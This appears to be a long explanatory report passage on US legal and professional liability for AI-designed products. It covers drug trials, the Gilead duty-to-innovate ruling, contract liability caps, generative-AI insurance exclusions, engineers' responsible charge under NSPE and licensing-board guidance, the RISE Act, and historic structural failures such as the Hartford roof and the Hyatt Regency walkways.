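People in clinical trials take a drug before anyone knows whether it is safe, and they agree to known risks in writing. In the United States, the company that sponsors the trial does not have to compensate everyone who gets hurt. For trials with more than minimal risk, federal rules require the consent form to state whether compensation or medical treatment is available, even if neither is. The form cannot make participants give up negligence claims, so an injured person can still sue the sponsor, the doctor who ran the trial or the hospital for negligence.

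The sponsor of a drug trial often promises to pay for treating injuries that the drug causes, and to indemnify the hospital if its staff followed the trial plan. But a promise to pay medical bills may not cover lost wages. European Union countries must have a system for compensating trial injuries, such as insurance or a guarantee.

The same rules apply to an AI-designed drug. A trial participant's strongest claim would probably be that the company failed to disclose a risk. If the company's model predicted liver damage and the consent form didn't mention it, a jury could see the problem without understanding the model.

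The FDA does not separately check the AI system that found the molecule. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development expressly excludes drug discovery. The draft covers AI used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it proposes seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. It would cover a model that is used to decide which trial participants can go home without overnight monitoring, but not one that designed the drug. That exclusion makes some sense because the trials test the drug directly.

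### Gilead and the safer molecule

AI systems may soon give drug companies long lists of molecules that look safer than the drugs they already sell. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court considered whether a company has to develop such a molecule.

Gilead Sciences sold TDF, an HIV drug that the FDA approved in 2001, and was also studying a related compound, TAF. In a 14-day trial, 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. Patients who had suffered kidney, bone or tooth injuries from TDF alleged that Gilead had known TAF was safer and held it back to make more money from both drugs. Gilead denied this, saying that TAF had not looked meaningfully better in 2004 and that a superior drug would have brought in an extra $1 billion.

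The patients conceded that TDF was not defective. They argued that Gilead had been negligent in delaying a different product, and an appeals court let the claim proceed in 2024. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one and ordered judgment for Gilead on all claims. The ruling ended the negligence claims of an estimated 24,000 patients, according to Word & Brown's *California’s Highest Court Rules For Gilead In ‘Duty To Innovate’ Case* (2026).

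Groban argues mainly that a company can know little about a drug's future when it stops developing it. Drugs that look good in small trials often fail in large ones, and fewer than one in eight that enter human trials win approval. Even if TAF had been approved, it would have helped a patient only if a doctor had prescribed it, and some doctors and patients still prefer TDF. Groban therefore considers a decision to stop development too far removed from an injury years later.

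The 3/*n* rule supports the first part of that argument. After a trial in which 20 people take a drug, a reaction that none of them had could still affect about one patient in seven. Two weeks is also far too short to reveal slow damage to bones.

Gilead had estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million. The court also worried that if early hints of safety created a duty to continue, companies might neglect diseases that have no treatment, or avoid studying backup drugs so as not to find such hints. In her dissent, Justice Evans focused on the allegation that Gilead had delayed TAF purely for profit, and said a jury should decide what the company knew. The majority replied that it had to judge drug companies as a group. That makes the rule predictable, but it also means the court never determined whether the allegation was true.

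A company whose AI system predicts that another molecule would be safer is in a stronger position than Gilead was, because a prediction is weaker evidence than a trial in people. If the system flagged ten molecules, developing them all at Gilead's estimated cost would take about $1 billion. In California, the company owes the people who take its existing, nondefective drug no duty to develop them.

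The protection has limits. Gibson Dunn, which represented industry groups on Gilead's side, notes in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* that the court did not squarely decide what happens once a safer drug has succeeded in large trials or won approval. The firm still expects claims in that situation to struggle. Patients who say the drug they took was itself defective can use the safer molecule as evidence of a better design, if federal law allows the claim. A company that tells doctors no safer candidate exists, when its own results suggest otherwise, may also face a fraud claim.

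The court left open whether manufacturers in other industries have a duty to bring out safer products. The injured cyclist's claim does not depend on such a duty, because the thin bracket was itself defective.

### When a chip costs its buyer only money

A faulty processor can stop a factory for a week without hurting anyone. The economic loss rule usually prevents the factory's owner from avoiding any limits in the contract by suing the chip's designer in tort.

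The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income after the turbines broke down at sea. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself. When a product breaks without hurting anyone, the buyer hasn't received what it paid for, which is what a warranty covers. Businesses can also negotiate over that risk and pay a lower price if they accept more of it.

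*East River* was a maritime case, so it did not bind state courts, but most states have adopted some version of the rule. If a robot maker installs an AI-designed chip that sometimes miscalculates, the rule's effect depends on what the chip damages.

| What happens | Likely claim in the United States |
|---|---|
| The robots stop, and the customer loses a week of production | Contract |
| The chip burns out the robot that contains it | Usually contract, because courts tend to treat the robot as one product |
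| The robot catches fire and burns the customer's warehouse | Tort, for damage to other property |
| The robot's arm swings the wrong way and breaks a worker's leg | Tort, for personal injury |

The design error is the same in all four rows. The firm that designed the chip cannot know in advance which row will apply, especially if it sells the chip to many manufacturers.

### Intel's division error

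Intel's Pentium processor shows how large a purely financial loss can get. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his computer was giving wrong answers in his research on prime numbers. The processor used a built-in table to do division, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

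People had designed the table, but an AI system could easily make the same mistake, and random testing was unlikely to find it. Intel estimated that the error affected about one random division in nine billion. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Comparing each entry in the table with the specification would have found it immediately.

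Intel had found the flaw before Nicely made it public, and it kept selling the processor. It said that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM calculated that a heavy user could encounter it every 24 days, and stopped shipping computers with the chip. Intel at first replaced processors only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. In December 1994, after weeks of bad publicity, it offered to replace the processor for any owner who asked, and it recorded a charge of $475 million, mainly for replacements and unsellable stock.

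No court had ordered Intel to do this. Its customers' anger and IBM's decision did more than tort law could have, since hardly anyone had an injury to sue over. The cost gave Intel a reason to check better, and it later made much more use of mathematical proofs in testing its arithmetic circuits. A small start-up selling an AI-designed chip would feel less of this pressure, because it has no famous brand to protect and a bill of even $5 million might put it out of business.

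### Following the loss through the contracts

American sales law automatically gives a business buyer a warranty that a merchant's goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but the contract usually overrides it. A seller can disclaim that warranty in conspicuous wording, limit the buyer to repair or replacement, and exclude lost profits. Courts are much less willing to enforce a limit on damages when consumer goods injure someone.

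The terms for AI systems shift even more of the risk to the customer. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users provide the service "as is" and say that users should not treat its output as "a sole source of truth". They cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months. A person who designs a circuit on a $20-a-month subscription could recover at most $240 from OpenAI.

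Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 make the customer responsible for evaluating whether an output suits its purpose, including whether a person needs to review it. They generally limit liability to 12 months of fees. Autodesk goes further by prohibiting the use of its software for parts that could injure someone, instead of limiting what the customer can claim.

In an invented example, the robot maker buys 20,000 AI-designed chips at $15 each, for $300,000. The chips turn out to be faulty, and replacing them in robots across the country costs $2 million. The contract caps the chip seller's liability at the price of the chips. The chip seller had paid $24,000 over the past year for its design agent, and the agent's vendor caps its own liability at that amount.

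| Company | Share of the $2 million if every cap applies and each seller pays up to its cap |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | $1,700,000 |
| Chip seller | $276,000 |
| Vendor of the design agent | $24,000 |

The vendor whose agent made the mistake pays 1.2 percent of the loss. It might pay nothing, because an "as is" clause makes it hard to show that the vendor broke any promise. The arrangement makes some sense for the vendor, which earned $24,000, did not know how many chips its customer would sell, and could not test them in a robot. But no other company in the chain can fix the agent for everyone, and $24,000 gives the vendor little incentive to do so.

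An indemnity could shift the loss back up the supply chain. Several large AI companies promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but those promises do not normally cover physical injuries or faulty chips. Copyright claims concern how the developer trained its model, which it controls, so it accepts that risk but leaves the risk from physical products to the customer. A small chip seller may offer a broader indemnity, but it can pay only what its assets and insurance cover.

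None of these caps limits what the injured worker can claim in tort, any more than Autodesk's terms limit the rider's claim.

### Insurers and the January 2026 exclusions

Many companies in these chains assume that their general liability policy will pay if a product injures someone, but that has become less certain since January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that US insurers can add to their policies. One of its new forms, *Exclusion* (2025), removes products liability cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another does the same for general liability policies as a whole. A third removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

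The form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An agent that draws a bracket or writes the code for a circuit almost certainly fits this definition. A conventional optimisation program that trims metal according to fixed equations probably does not, because it is not trained on data. A bike maker that used a language model to design a weak bracket could therefore lose its cover while another that designed an equally weak bracket with a conventional program kept it.

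It is unclear how direct the connection must be. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the broader form may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. The bike maker would answer that the rider's injury arose from its own decision to sell an untested part. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly, which would help the bike maker, but many read "arising out of" broadly. No leading case has settled how these forms apply, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

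The form also removes the same cover from a company that spent six weeks testing an AI-made bracket as from one that approved it in ten minutes. Insurers could charge lower premiums to companies that test, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but a blanket exclusion gives them no reason to ask about testing.

California's AI statute stops the bike maker from defending against the rider's claim by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. But it doesn't stop the insurer from invoking the exclusion because the harm arose from the agent. The bike maker could then owe the rider $100,000 and have to pay it all itself.

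The forms are optional, and in July 2026 Verisk did not know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the forms, and that she expected insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly. She also thought some insurers would cover the risk for a higher premium, since a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to companies that use it everywhere. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover the risk.

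General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, and they usually exclude the cost of replacing the policyholder's own product. A chip seller therefore needs errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, for its customers' financial losses. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other kinds of policy. The exclusion applies to a policyholder's failure to identify AI-made content from a third party, so a company might lose cover because a subcontractor used an AI agent without telling it.

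### Who expects to pay

Together, the contracts and exclusions leave most of the loss with the company that puts the product on the market, in the "squeezed middle" that A&O Shearman describes. They are better evidence of what companies want than of what they expect. Software firms sold programs "as is" decades before language models existed, so those clauses are weak evidence of how dangerous developers think AI designs are. The insurance exclusions are more informative because insurers had to ask for something new, but they may reflect uncertainty more than a forecast of heavy losses. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

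The trend doesn't seem to have started with defective designs either, since McMullin said that most AI lawsuits so far have been about matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. Insurers have little experience of injuries from AI-designed products, and a company that wants cover for such a product may have to show them how it checks its designs.

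## What the law and the profession require of the reviewing engineer

A company that has to show an insurer how it checks its designs will often point to the engineer who approved them. At the bike maker, that engineer spent ten minutes reviewing the agent's bracket. In tort law, the short review matters only if it was careless and somebody got hurt as a result. The engineering profession has its own rules, which a hasty approval can violate even if nothing breaks. But those rules mainly bind licensed engineers, and the bike maker's engineer probably has no licence.

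### What counts as reasonable care

In a professional negligence case, expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a reasonably prudent engineer would have done. The rider's expert might testify that any competent engineer asks whether a part that supports a rider can withstand repeated loads, and that checking the agent's summary for this takes a minute.

Reasonable care doesn't guarantee a safe design. If the engineer had run a proper fatigue analysis and the bracket had cracked anyway because of some unusual vibration, the engineer would probably not have been negligent. The bike maker could still be strictly liable for the same bracket.

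*The Engineer's Dilemma* describes an AI model that proposes a structural detail for a load-bearing column with a lower safety factor than the building code requires. An engineer who approves it has probably breached the duty of care, whatever the reasons for the design. Where no code settles the matter, courts look at how the engineer worked, including whether the engineer disclosed known risks and could fall back on conventional methods. A conventional calculation that confirms the AI system's result would therefore help the engineer in court. If it covered fatigue, it would also have revealed the bracket's weakness.

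What counts as prudent can change as engineers' habits change. Courts once regarded finite-element analysis as novel and now treat it as standard practice. The same could happen with design agents, and an engineer might one day be careless for not using one to look for weak points. But habits can also get worse. If most engineers start approving agent-designed parts after ten minutes of review, the defense's expert can truthfully say that ten minutes is normal. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may find a whole industry's custom careless, as Judge Hand did in 1932 in a case about tugboats without working radios, but courts tend to defer more to the customs of a profession.

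An engineer can owe this care to people who did not hire them. In *Beacon Residential Community Association v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), the California Supreme Court allowed condominium owners to sue the building's principal architects for negligent design, although the owners had no contract with them. By similar reasoning, an engineer who approves a bicycle part could owe care to the bicycle's rider.

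### Licensed engineers and product engineers

American states license engineers much as they license doctors. A licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the plans for a bridge or a water system, and a state board can discipline an engineer who misuses the seal. Most states exempt from licensing at least some engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products, so a company can design bicycles, appliances or chips without a licensed engineer.

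Suppose the bike maker had instead hired a licensed consultant to design the bracket with the same agent and seal the drawing.

| | Unlicensed employee of the bike maker | Licensed consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally covers the engineer's share of the damages | The employer or its insurer | The consultant's firm or its insurer, and sometimes the consultant personally |
| Whether a licensing board can act if nothing breaks | Usually not | Yes |
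| What the engineer can do if told to approve a substandard design | Refuse, and perhaps lose the job | Refuse, citing a professional duty, and perhaps lose the client |

The consultant and the bike maker may have agreed to cap the damages between them. According to *The Engineer's Dilemma*, courts typically don't enforce terms that completely excuse a professional from gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

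The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants states to abolish the exemptions. It argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to put safety above all other considerations. Its members would gain from a wider licensing requirement, but the argument has some force in the bracket case, since nobody at the bike maker had such a duty. The society's code tells engineers not to seal plans that fall below engineering standards. If a client or employer insists, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. An employee with forty designs waiting could cite such a rule when asking a manager for more time.

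The usual argument for the exemption is that the manufacturer is already liable for its products. That liability protects the rider's claim for damages, at least while the bike maker is solvent. It does less to ensure a good review, because the exempt engineer does not have to satisfy any outside body.

### Responsible charge

A licensed engineer may seal a design only if they were in responsible charge of the work. The model law published by NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". State definitions vary, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) advises engineers to check their own state's.

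NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* has a stricter definition. The engineer must be active in the work "from conception to completion" and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise whoever makes them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count. The bike maker's engineer did only that, so a licensed engineer who did the same could not properly have sealed the bracket.

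The society's Board of Ethical Review publishes advisory opinions on how the code applies to particular situations. The board needed several attempts to work out how much involvement is enough, and NSPE summarizes three of those opinions in a later case.

- In case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that other engineers had prepared. He had helped set the concept and the requirements, and he answered questions as the work went on. But he had too many projects to check the designs in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical, and read the words "direction and control" so strictly that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally.
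- Many engineers objected that this was not how firms operated. In case 90-6, about computer-aided drafting, the board accepted that the code must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard". It said that the chief engineer could have sealed the plans if he had checked them "in some detail".
- In case 91-8, technicians inspected sites for a fuel company with no engineer present. Their supervising engineer could certify the results after a careful and detailed review.

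The chief engineer's case shows that early involvement is not enough without a check. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* shows that the engineer also needs control over the work. In that case, an engineer designed the part that connected a manufacturer's alarm system to existing speakers, then sealed the manufacturer's plans for the system. The board thought it far better to seal only the connecting part, because the engineer had no control over the manufacturer's work.

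Some state boards require less and let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated", which could include a design that someone else has already finished.

### Case 24-2

The board applied these ideas to AI in its opinion in case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had to prepare a report and a set of plans and specifications for the same client. The report was on a newly recognized pollutant and included an analysis of groundwater data from a site that Engineer A had been observing for more than a year. The plans and specifications were for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had recently retired.

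Engineer A used AI for both jobs and treated the results very differently.

| | The report | The plans |
|---|---|---|
| How AI was used | Engineer A entered the client's information and refined the prompts until a draft emerged | Engineer A entered the client's information into a drafting tool that was new to the market and that Engineer A had never used |
| How Engineer A checked the result | Compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied phrases and edited the wording | Gave the plans a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
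| What the client found | A usable report that seemed to have two authors | Misaligned dimensions, and missing safety features that local regulations required |

The board reached three conclusions:

1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission, which the board considered equivalent to publishing it, and had not included the necessary technical citations.
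2. Using AI to draft the plans was not wrong in itself. Sealing them without having maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output was unethical.
3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI, unless their contract required it. The board still advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant part in the work.

The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, where it found that AI had shaped both documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure. The opinion therefore leaves engineers without a clear answer on whether to disclose an AI agent's work. Disclosure would have been useful here because a client who knows that software drew the plans has a reason to check them more carefully.

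The second conclusion is clearer, but the reasoning is less strict than it looks. The board quoted the society's definition, under which reviewing finished work is not enough. Yet it accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control, largely because of what Engineer A did after the software wrote the draft. Engineer A had supplied the information for the plans in much the same way as for the report, so the two jobs differed mostly in how well Engineer A checked the results.

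It also helped that the client read the plans carefully and found the errors, because the board inferred from them that the review had been insufficient. Nobody was hurt, so a negligence claim for injury would have failed, but the ethics rule could still apply. The ethics rule therefore governs checking more directly than negligence does. But somebody has to notice the problem and complain, and a rider can't inspect a bracket for fatigue before buying the bike.

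### Taking charge of an agent's work

An engineer who follows the society's position statement cannot properly seal a design that an agent completed alone, however good the review. Two days of checking, with a separate fatigue simulation, would find the weakness in the bracket, but the engineer would still have become involved only after the design was complete. In a state that accepts documents an engineer has "critically examined and evaluated", the same review might be enough for the engineer to seal the design.

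The stricter rule can improve safety because an engineer who follows a design from the start sees the assumptions behind it. The bracket's weakness began with the assumption that testing it under a single steady load was enough. The finished drawing doesn't show that assumption, so a reviewer who starts with the drawing has to think of the missing test on their own.

An engineer can be involved without drawing anything. In case 24-2, the board compares an AI system with an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only if they meet professional standards. For the bracket, that could mean four steps:

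1. Write down how riders load the bike, including the repeated bumps.
2. Approve the agent's list of tests before it starts.
3. Look at the candidate shapes before the agent settles on one, and ask why it rejected the others.
4. Run a fatigue calculation with separate software before sealing the drawing.

Some existing systems would make this fairly easy. The system that designed the wind turbine foundation works in four phases, and an engineer could review each one before the next begins. Verkor's processor agent writes a proposal first, so an engineer could read it before the agent spends hours on the layout. Architect Labs advertised that no human had intervened in the design of its Redwood chip below the specification. An engineer would struggle to claim responsible charge of everything that followed, although chip companies generally don't need an engineer to seal a circuit design.

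The comparison with an intern has limits. The board says that the engineer in charge must provide critical discussion and mentorship, and that AI cannot replicate these. An engineer who has supervised an intern for a year also knows which mistakes the intern tends to make, but an AI agent's developer may replace the underlying model before an engineer has learned this about the agent.

These four steps could take most of a day. An engineer who has to approve forty designs a week can't do that for each one, and is in much the same position as the chief engineer in case 86-2. Firms could hire more engineers or approve fewer designs. They could also ask the profession to relax its rule, citing as precedent case 90-6, in which the board said that the code must reflect prevailing practice.

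### What the licensing boards say about AI

NCEES adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI at its 2025 annual meeting (NCEES, 2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) included the full text, position statement 6.10, with its January letter to engineers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) had approved its own *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025.

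| | NCEES position statement 6.10 | North Carolina guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None until a state adopts it | Guidance on the state's binding rule about seals |
| During the design | Oversee and validate all critical processes | Review work in progress, and control the data that goes into the AI system |
| Before using the result | Perform "independent checks" of its accuracy and reliability | Understand the result and be able to reproduce it without AI |
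| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, calculations, assessments of the tool and validation procedures |
| Competence | Don't use AI to work outside one's field | The same |

Both documents leave the engineer fully responsible, and the ten-minute approval would fall short of both. The NCEES statement comes closer to calling for full verification because it specifies an independent check, but it doesn't define "independent". A second AI model might count as independent while missing many of the same errors as the first.

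The North Carolina requirement to reproduce the output is harder to apply. An engineer can confirm that a bracket is strong enough without being able to find the same shape unaided. A literal reading of the guidelines would restrict AI to work that the engineer could do without it, only more slowly, and would rule out many of the unusual shapes for which companies buy these tools. A looser reading would require the engineer to be able to reproduce the calculations that show the design is safe, which would allow those shapes and still require a real check. But the guidelines refer to results that a licensee can have "fully understood, replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced", which gives some support to the literal reading.

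Changes in 2026 have been modest. Idaho's board circulated the NCEES statement but told engineers it was not part of the state's law or rules. The board had noticed a national increase in plans and technical analyses made with AI and expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

In June, NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) published a framework by Chantell Cornett, who represents the public on Arizona's licensing board. Cornett thinks that an investigator should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with enough oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett also recommends that firms use AI for scheduling and correspondence before they use it on work that an engineer will seal. Idaho's letter suggests that many engineers have gone straight to using it on sealed work.

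None of the 96 motions in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the agenda for the council's August meeting, had a title that mentioned AI or responsible charge. The education committee suggested training on how to stay in responsible charge when using AI, and a database of what each state allows. Other committees dealt with the older problem of people selling engineering work on freelance websites under copied or invented seals. A buyer who sees a seal can't be sure that the named engineer directed the design, or even saw it.

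### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill that would protect a model developer from civil liability for its system's errors when a licensed professional uses the system to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced it on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. Its proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

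To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the system and keep them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The other is the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the system's behavior. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each redaction. It would also have to clearly tell professionals about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

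The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way for the system to fail. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its agent omits fatigue checks unless the user asks for them. If it hasn't told its customers by 31 March and someone is later injured as a result, it loses its protection for that injury. The protection never covers recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud.

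The developer of the bracket agent probably couldn't use this protection against the rider in the original case. The bill covers professionals who serve clients and have a licence or other authorization to practise from a federal or state authority. The bike maker's engineer is an employee and probably needs no licence. If a licensed consultant had designed the bracket with the agent, the developer would have a much better argument. The rider would not be the consultant's client, but the bill's wording covers any state-law claim over an error arising from this kind of use.

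Suppose the rider in that second case has $100,000 in losses, and a jury would put 50 percent of the fault on the bike maker, 30 percent on the developer and 20 percent on the consultant. The bill doesn't specify what happens to an immune developer's share. If state law makes each defendant pay only its own share and lets the jury assign fault to an immune company, the rider collects $70,000. If the jury must leave the developer out and divides the fault between the other two in the same proportions, the bike maker pays about $71,400 and the consultant about $28,600.

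### The engineer as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Critics can object that the RISE Act would let the developer avoid paying by publishing a list of weaknesses, even though the developer decides which tests the agent runs by default. A cautious developer might list dozens, most of them irrelevant to any one job, and leave the consultant to work out which ones matter for a bracket. The developer could also require in its terms that a licensed engineer approve every design. The engineer's signature would then help secure the developer's immunity, whether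 or not the engineer had time to check anything.

Supporters can reply that only the engineer knows how the part will be used. The developer sells the same agent to thousands of firms and can't know that this part will hold a bicycle fork under a heavy load on rough streets. The engineer knows this and knows that metal fatigues. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) names engineers among the professionals who would keep a legal duty to verify an AI system's output. In the office's view, the required disclosures would let these professionals understand what the system can and cannot do before they rely on it.

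The reply is convincing when the engineer is a consultant who chose the agent, wrote the instructions, read the warning about fatigue and had a week to test the result. It is much weaker when the engineer received a finished design and had an hour to approve it. The bill treats both engineers the same, because the developer's immunity depends on what it disclosed, not on whether the engineer could act on the disclosure.

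The bill also requires nothing of the company that sets the deadline. It doesn't change the bike maker's own liability, so the company would still have a financial reason to allow enough time. An employee who approves a bad design usually doesn't pay the damages, but may be fired while the manager who allowed ten minutes for the review stays in their job.

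## Past failures in which a design was approved without a real check

The ten-minute approval of the bracket is invented, but investigators have documented many real approvals like it. Three of the best-known involved an arena roof in Connecticut, two hotel walkways in Missouri and an offshore platform in Norway. People designed all three, relying heavily on computers for two of them. Unlike laboratory experiments, the investigations can show how an unchecked design got past experienced firms, and later accounts can show who paid.

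### The Hartford roof

The engineers of the Hartford Civic Center proposed an unusual steel roof frame resting on only four columns. The design saved the city half a million dollars, according to Connecticut Public (2012). *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes how the engineers relied on a state-of-the-art computer analysis to confirm that the cheaper roof was safe.

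The weight of the roof squeezed the long bars in the frame's top layer from both ends. A slender bar under such a load can buckle, which means it suddenly bows sideways. The standard formula puts the buckling load at *P* = π²*EI*/*L*², where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and *L* is the distance between braces. Doubling that distance cuts the buckling load to a quarter. The design called for a brace every 4.57 metres, but the bars along the edges of the finished roof were braced only every 9.14 metres.

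The computer model could not show the problem because it left out the smaller bars meant to brace the long ones, as well as some of the places where the roof's weight pressed on the frame. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, found some bars overloaded by 852 percent, or carrying more than nine times the load they should have.

The roof showed repeated signs of trouble. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told the engineers that some joints were sagging too much, but nobody acted. After hydraulic jacks lifted the frame into place, it sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. The engineers said such differences were to be expected. Panels for the outside edge then didn't fit, and the project manager told the subcontractor to fix the problem or be held responsible for the delay. In 1974 a member of the public asked about the sag, and the engineers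 and the contractor assured the city that everything was fine.

The roof collapsed under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had gone home. Nobody was hurt. The load that night was about half what the roof should have been able to carry.

Taking the sag seriously would have been the easiest check. It was measured on the roof itself, independently of the computer model, and it showed that the model was wrong. The city could also have insisted on the outside review it usually required for a project of this size. The investigators thought that review would probably have exposed the errors. The architect had recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee construction, but the construction manager refused, calling it a waste of money.

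Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski on why computer-aided designs may be especially vulnerable. When engineers calculated by hand, they usually made parts stronger than necessary. A computer lets them trim every part to the minimum, which leaves little room for a mistake. AI systems that take steel out of a turbine foundation or a bracket can remove the same margin.

All the parties settled out of court six years after the collapse, so no court ruled on who was responsible. Martin and Delatte do not report how the parties divided the loss. The construction manager denied responsibility, arguing that the design was at fault. A consultant for the architect's insurer, which had a financial stake in the finding, blamed a faulty weld that held up the scoreboard. This conflicted with the conclusions of all the other investigators.

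### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186 (*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988). The most probable cause was that the connections between the walkways and the steel rods holding them up were too weak, according to the US standards agency NIST (2011).

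In the original design, long rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, and each walkway hung from the rods separately. The steel fabricator, Havens, asked to use two sets of shorter rods instead, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. The ceiling rods would carry the same total weight, but the upper walkway's connections to them would have to hold twice as much, just as a person hanging from a rope has to hold twice as much if someone below lets go of the rope and grabs their ankles.

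The original connection had only 60 percent of the strength the building code required. The change doubled the load on it, leaving it with 31 percent of the required strength. A calculation for a single connection would have revealed this weakness, unlike the Pentium's division error, which random tests were very unlikely to find.

Nobody did that calculation because the two firms had misunderstood each other. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at G.C.E. International, testified that he expected Havens to design the connections. But his drawings looked as if he had already designed them, and Havens relied on that.

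Three later reviews could have caught the mistake:

1. Havens sent its detailed drawings to G.C.E. for approval. The firm received 42 drawings on 16 February 1979 and returned them, stamped as reviewed, ten days later, according to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, an account on engineering.com. A technician had asked Duncan about the rods and heard that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". G.C.E.'s own procedures required a detailed check of such connections, but nobody made one.
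2. One of the architects asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was safe. Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations.
3. Part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

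The third failure is the most troubling, because the owner had recognised the need for a check and paid for one. The false report looked to the owner just like one from a proper review.

Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan, Gillum and the firm, and the court upheld the decision. Putting his seal on the structural drawings had made Gillum responsible for the whole engineering project under state law. The engineers argued that they had followed custom by letting fabricators design connections. The court held that custom was irrelevant because the statute placed the duty on the licensed engineer, although custom can help a professional in a negligence case.

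The statute exempted the fabricator's employees from licensing, as most states exempt engineers like the bike maker's. The court found it inconceivable that lawmakers meant to let licensed engineers escape responsibility for decisions made by unlicensed people. By the same reasoning, an engineer in Missouri who seals an AI agent's drawing would struggle to blame the agent.

The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen. But the board did not file its complaint until February 1984, more than two and a half years after the collapse. The rules on responsible charge applied to the inadequate reviews from the start, but they did not lead anyone to check the connection before the walkways fell.

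Most of the financial loss fell on Hallmark, the greeting card company that had developed the hotel. It paid $140 million in settlements and judgments, according to Popular Mechanics' *The Fatal Engineering Flaw Behind the Deadliest Building Collapse in US History*. The largest settlement, $12 million, went to a woman who had lost the use of her arms and legs. G.C.E.'s fee for the hotel was $247,500. Prosecutors never filed criminal charges, according to EBSCO.

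### The Sleipner A platform

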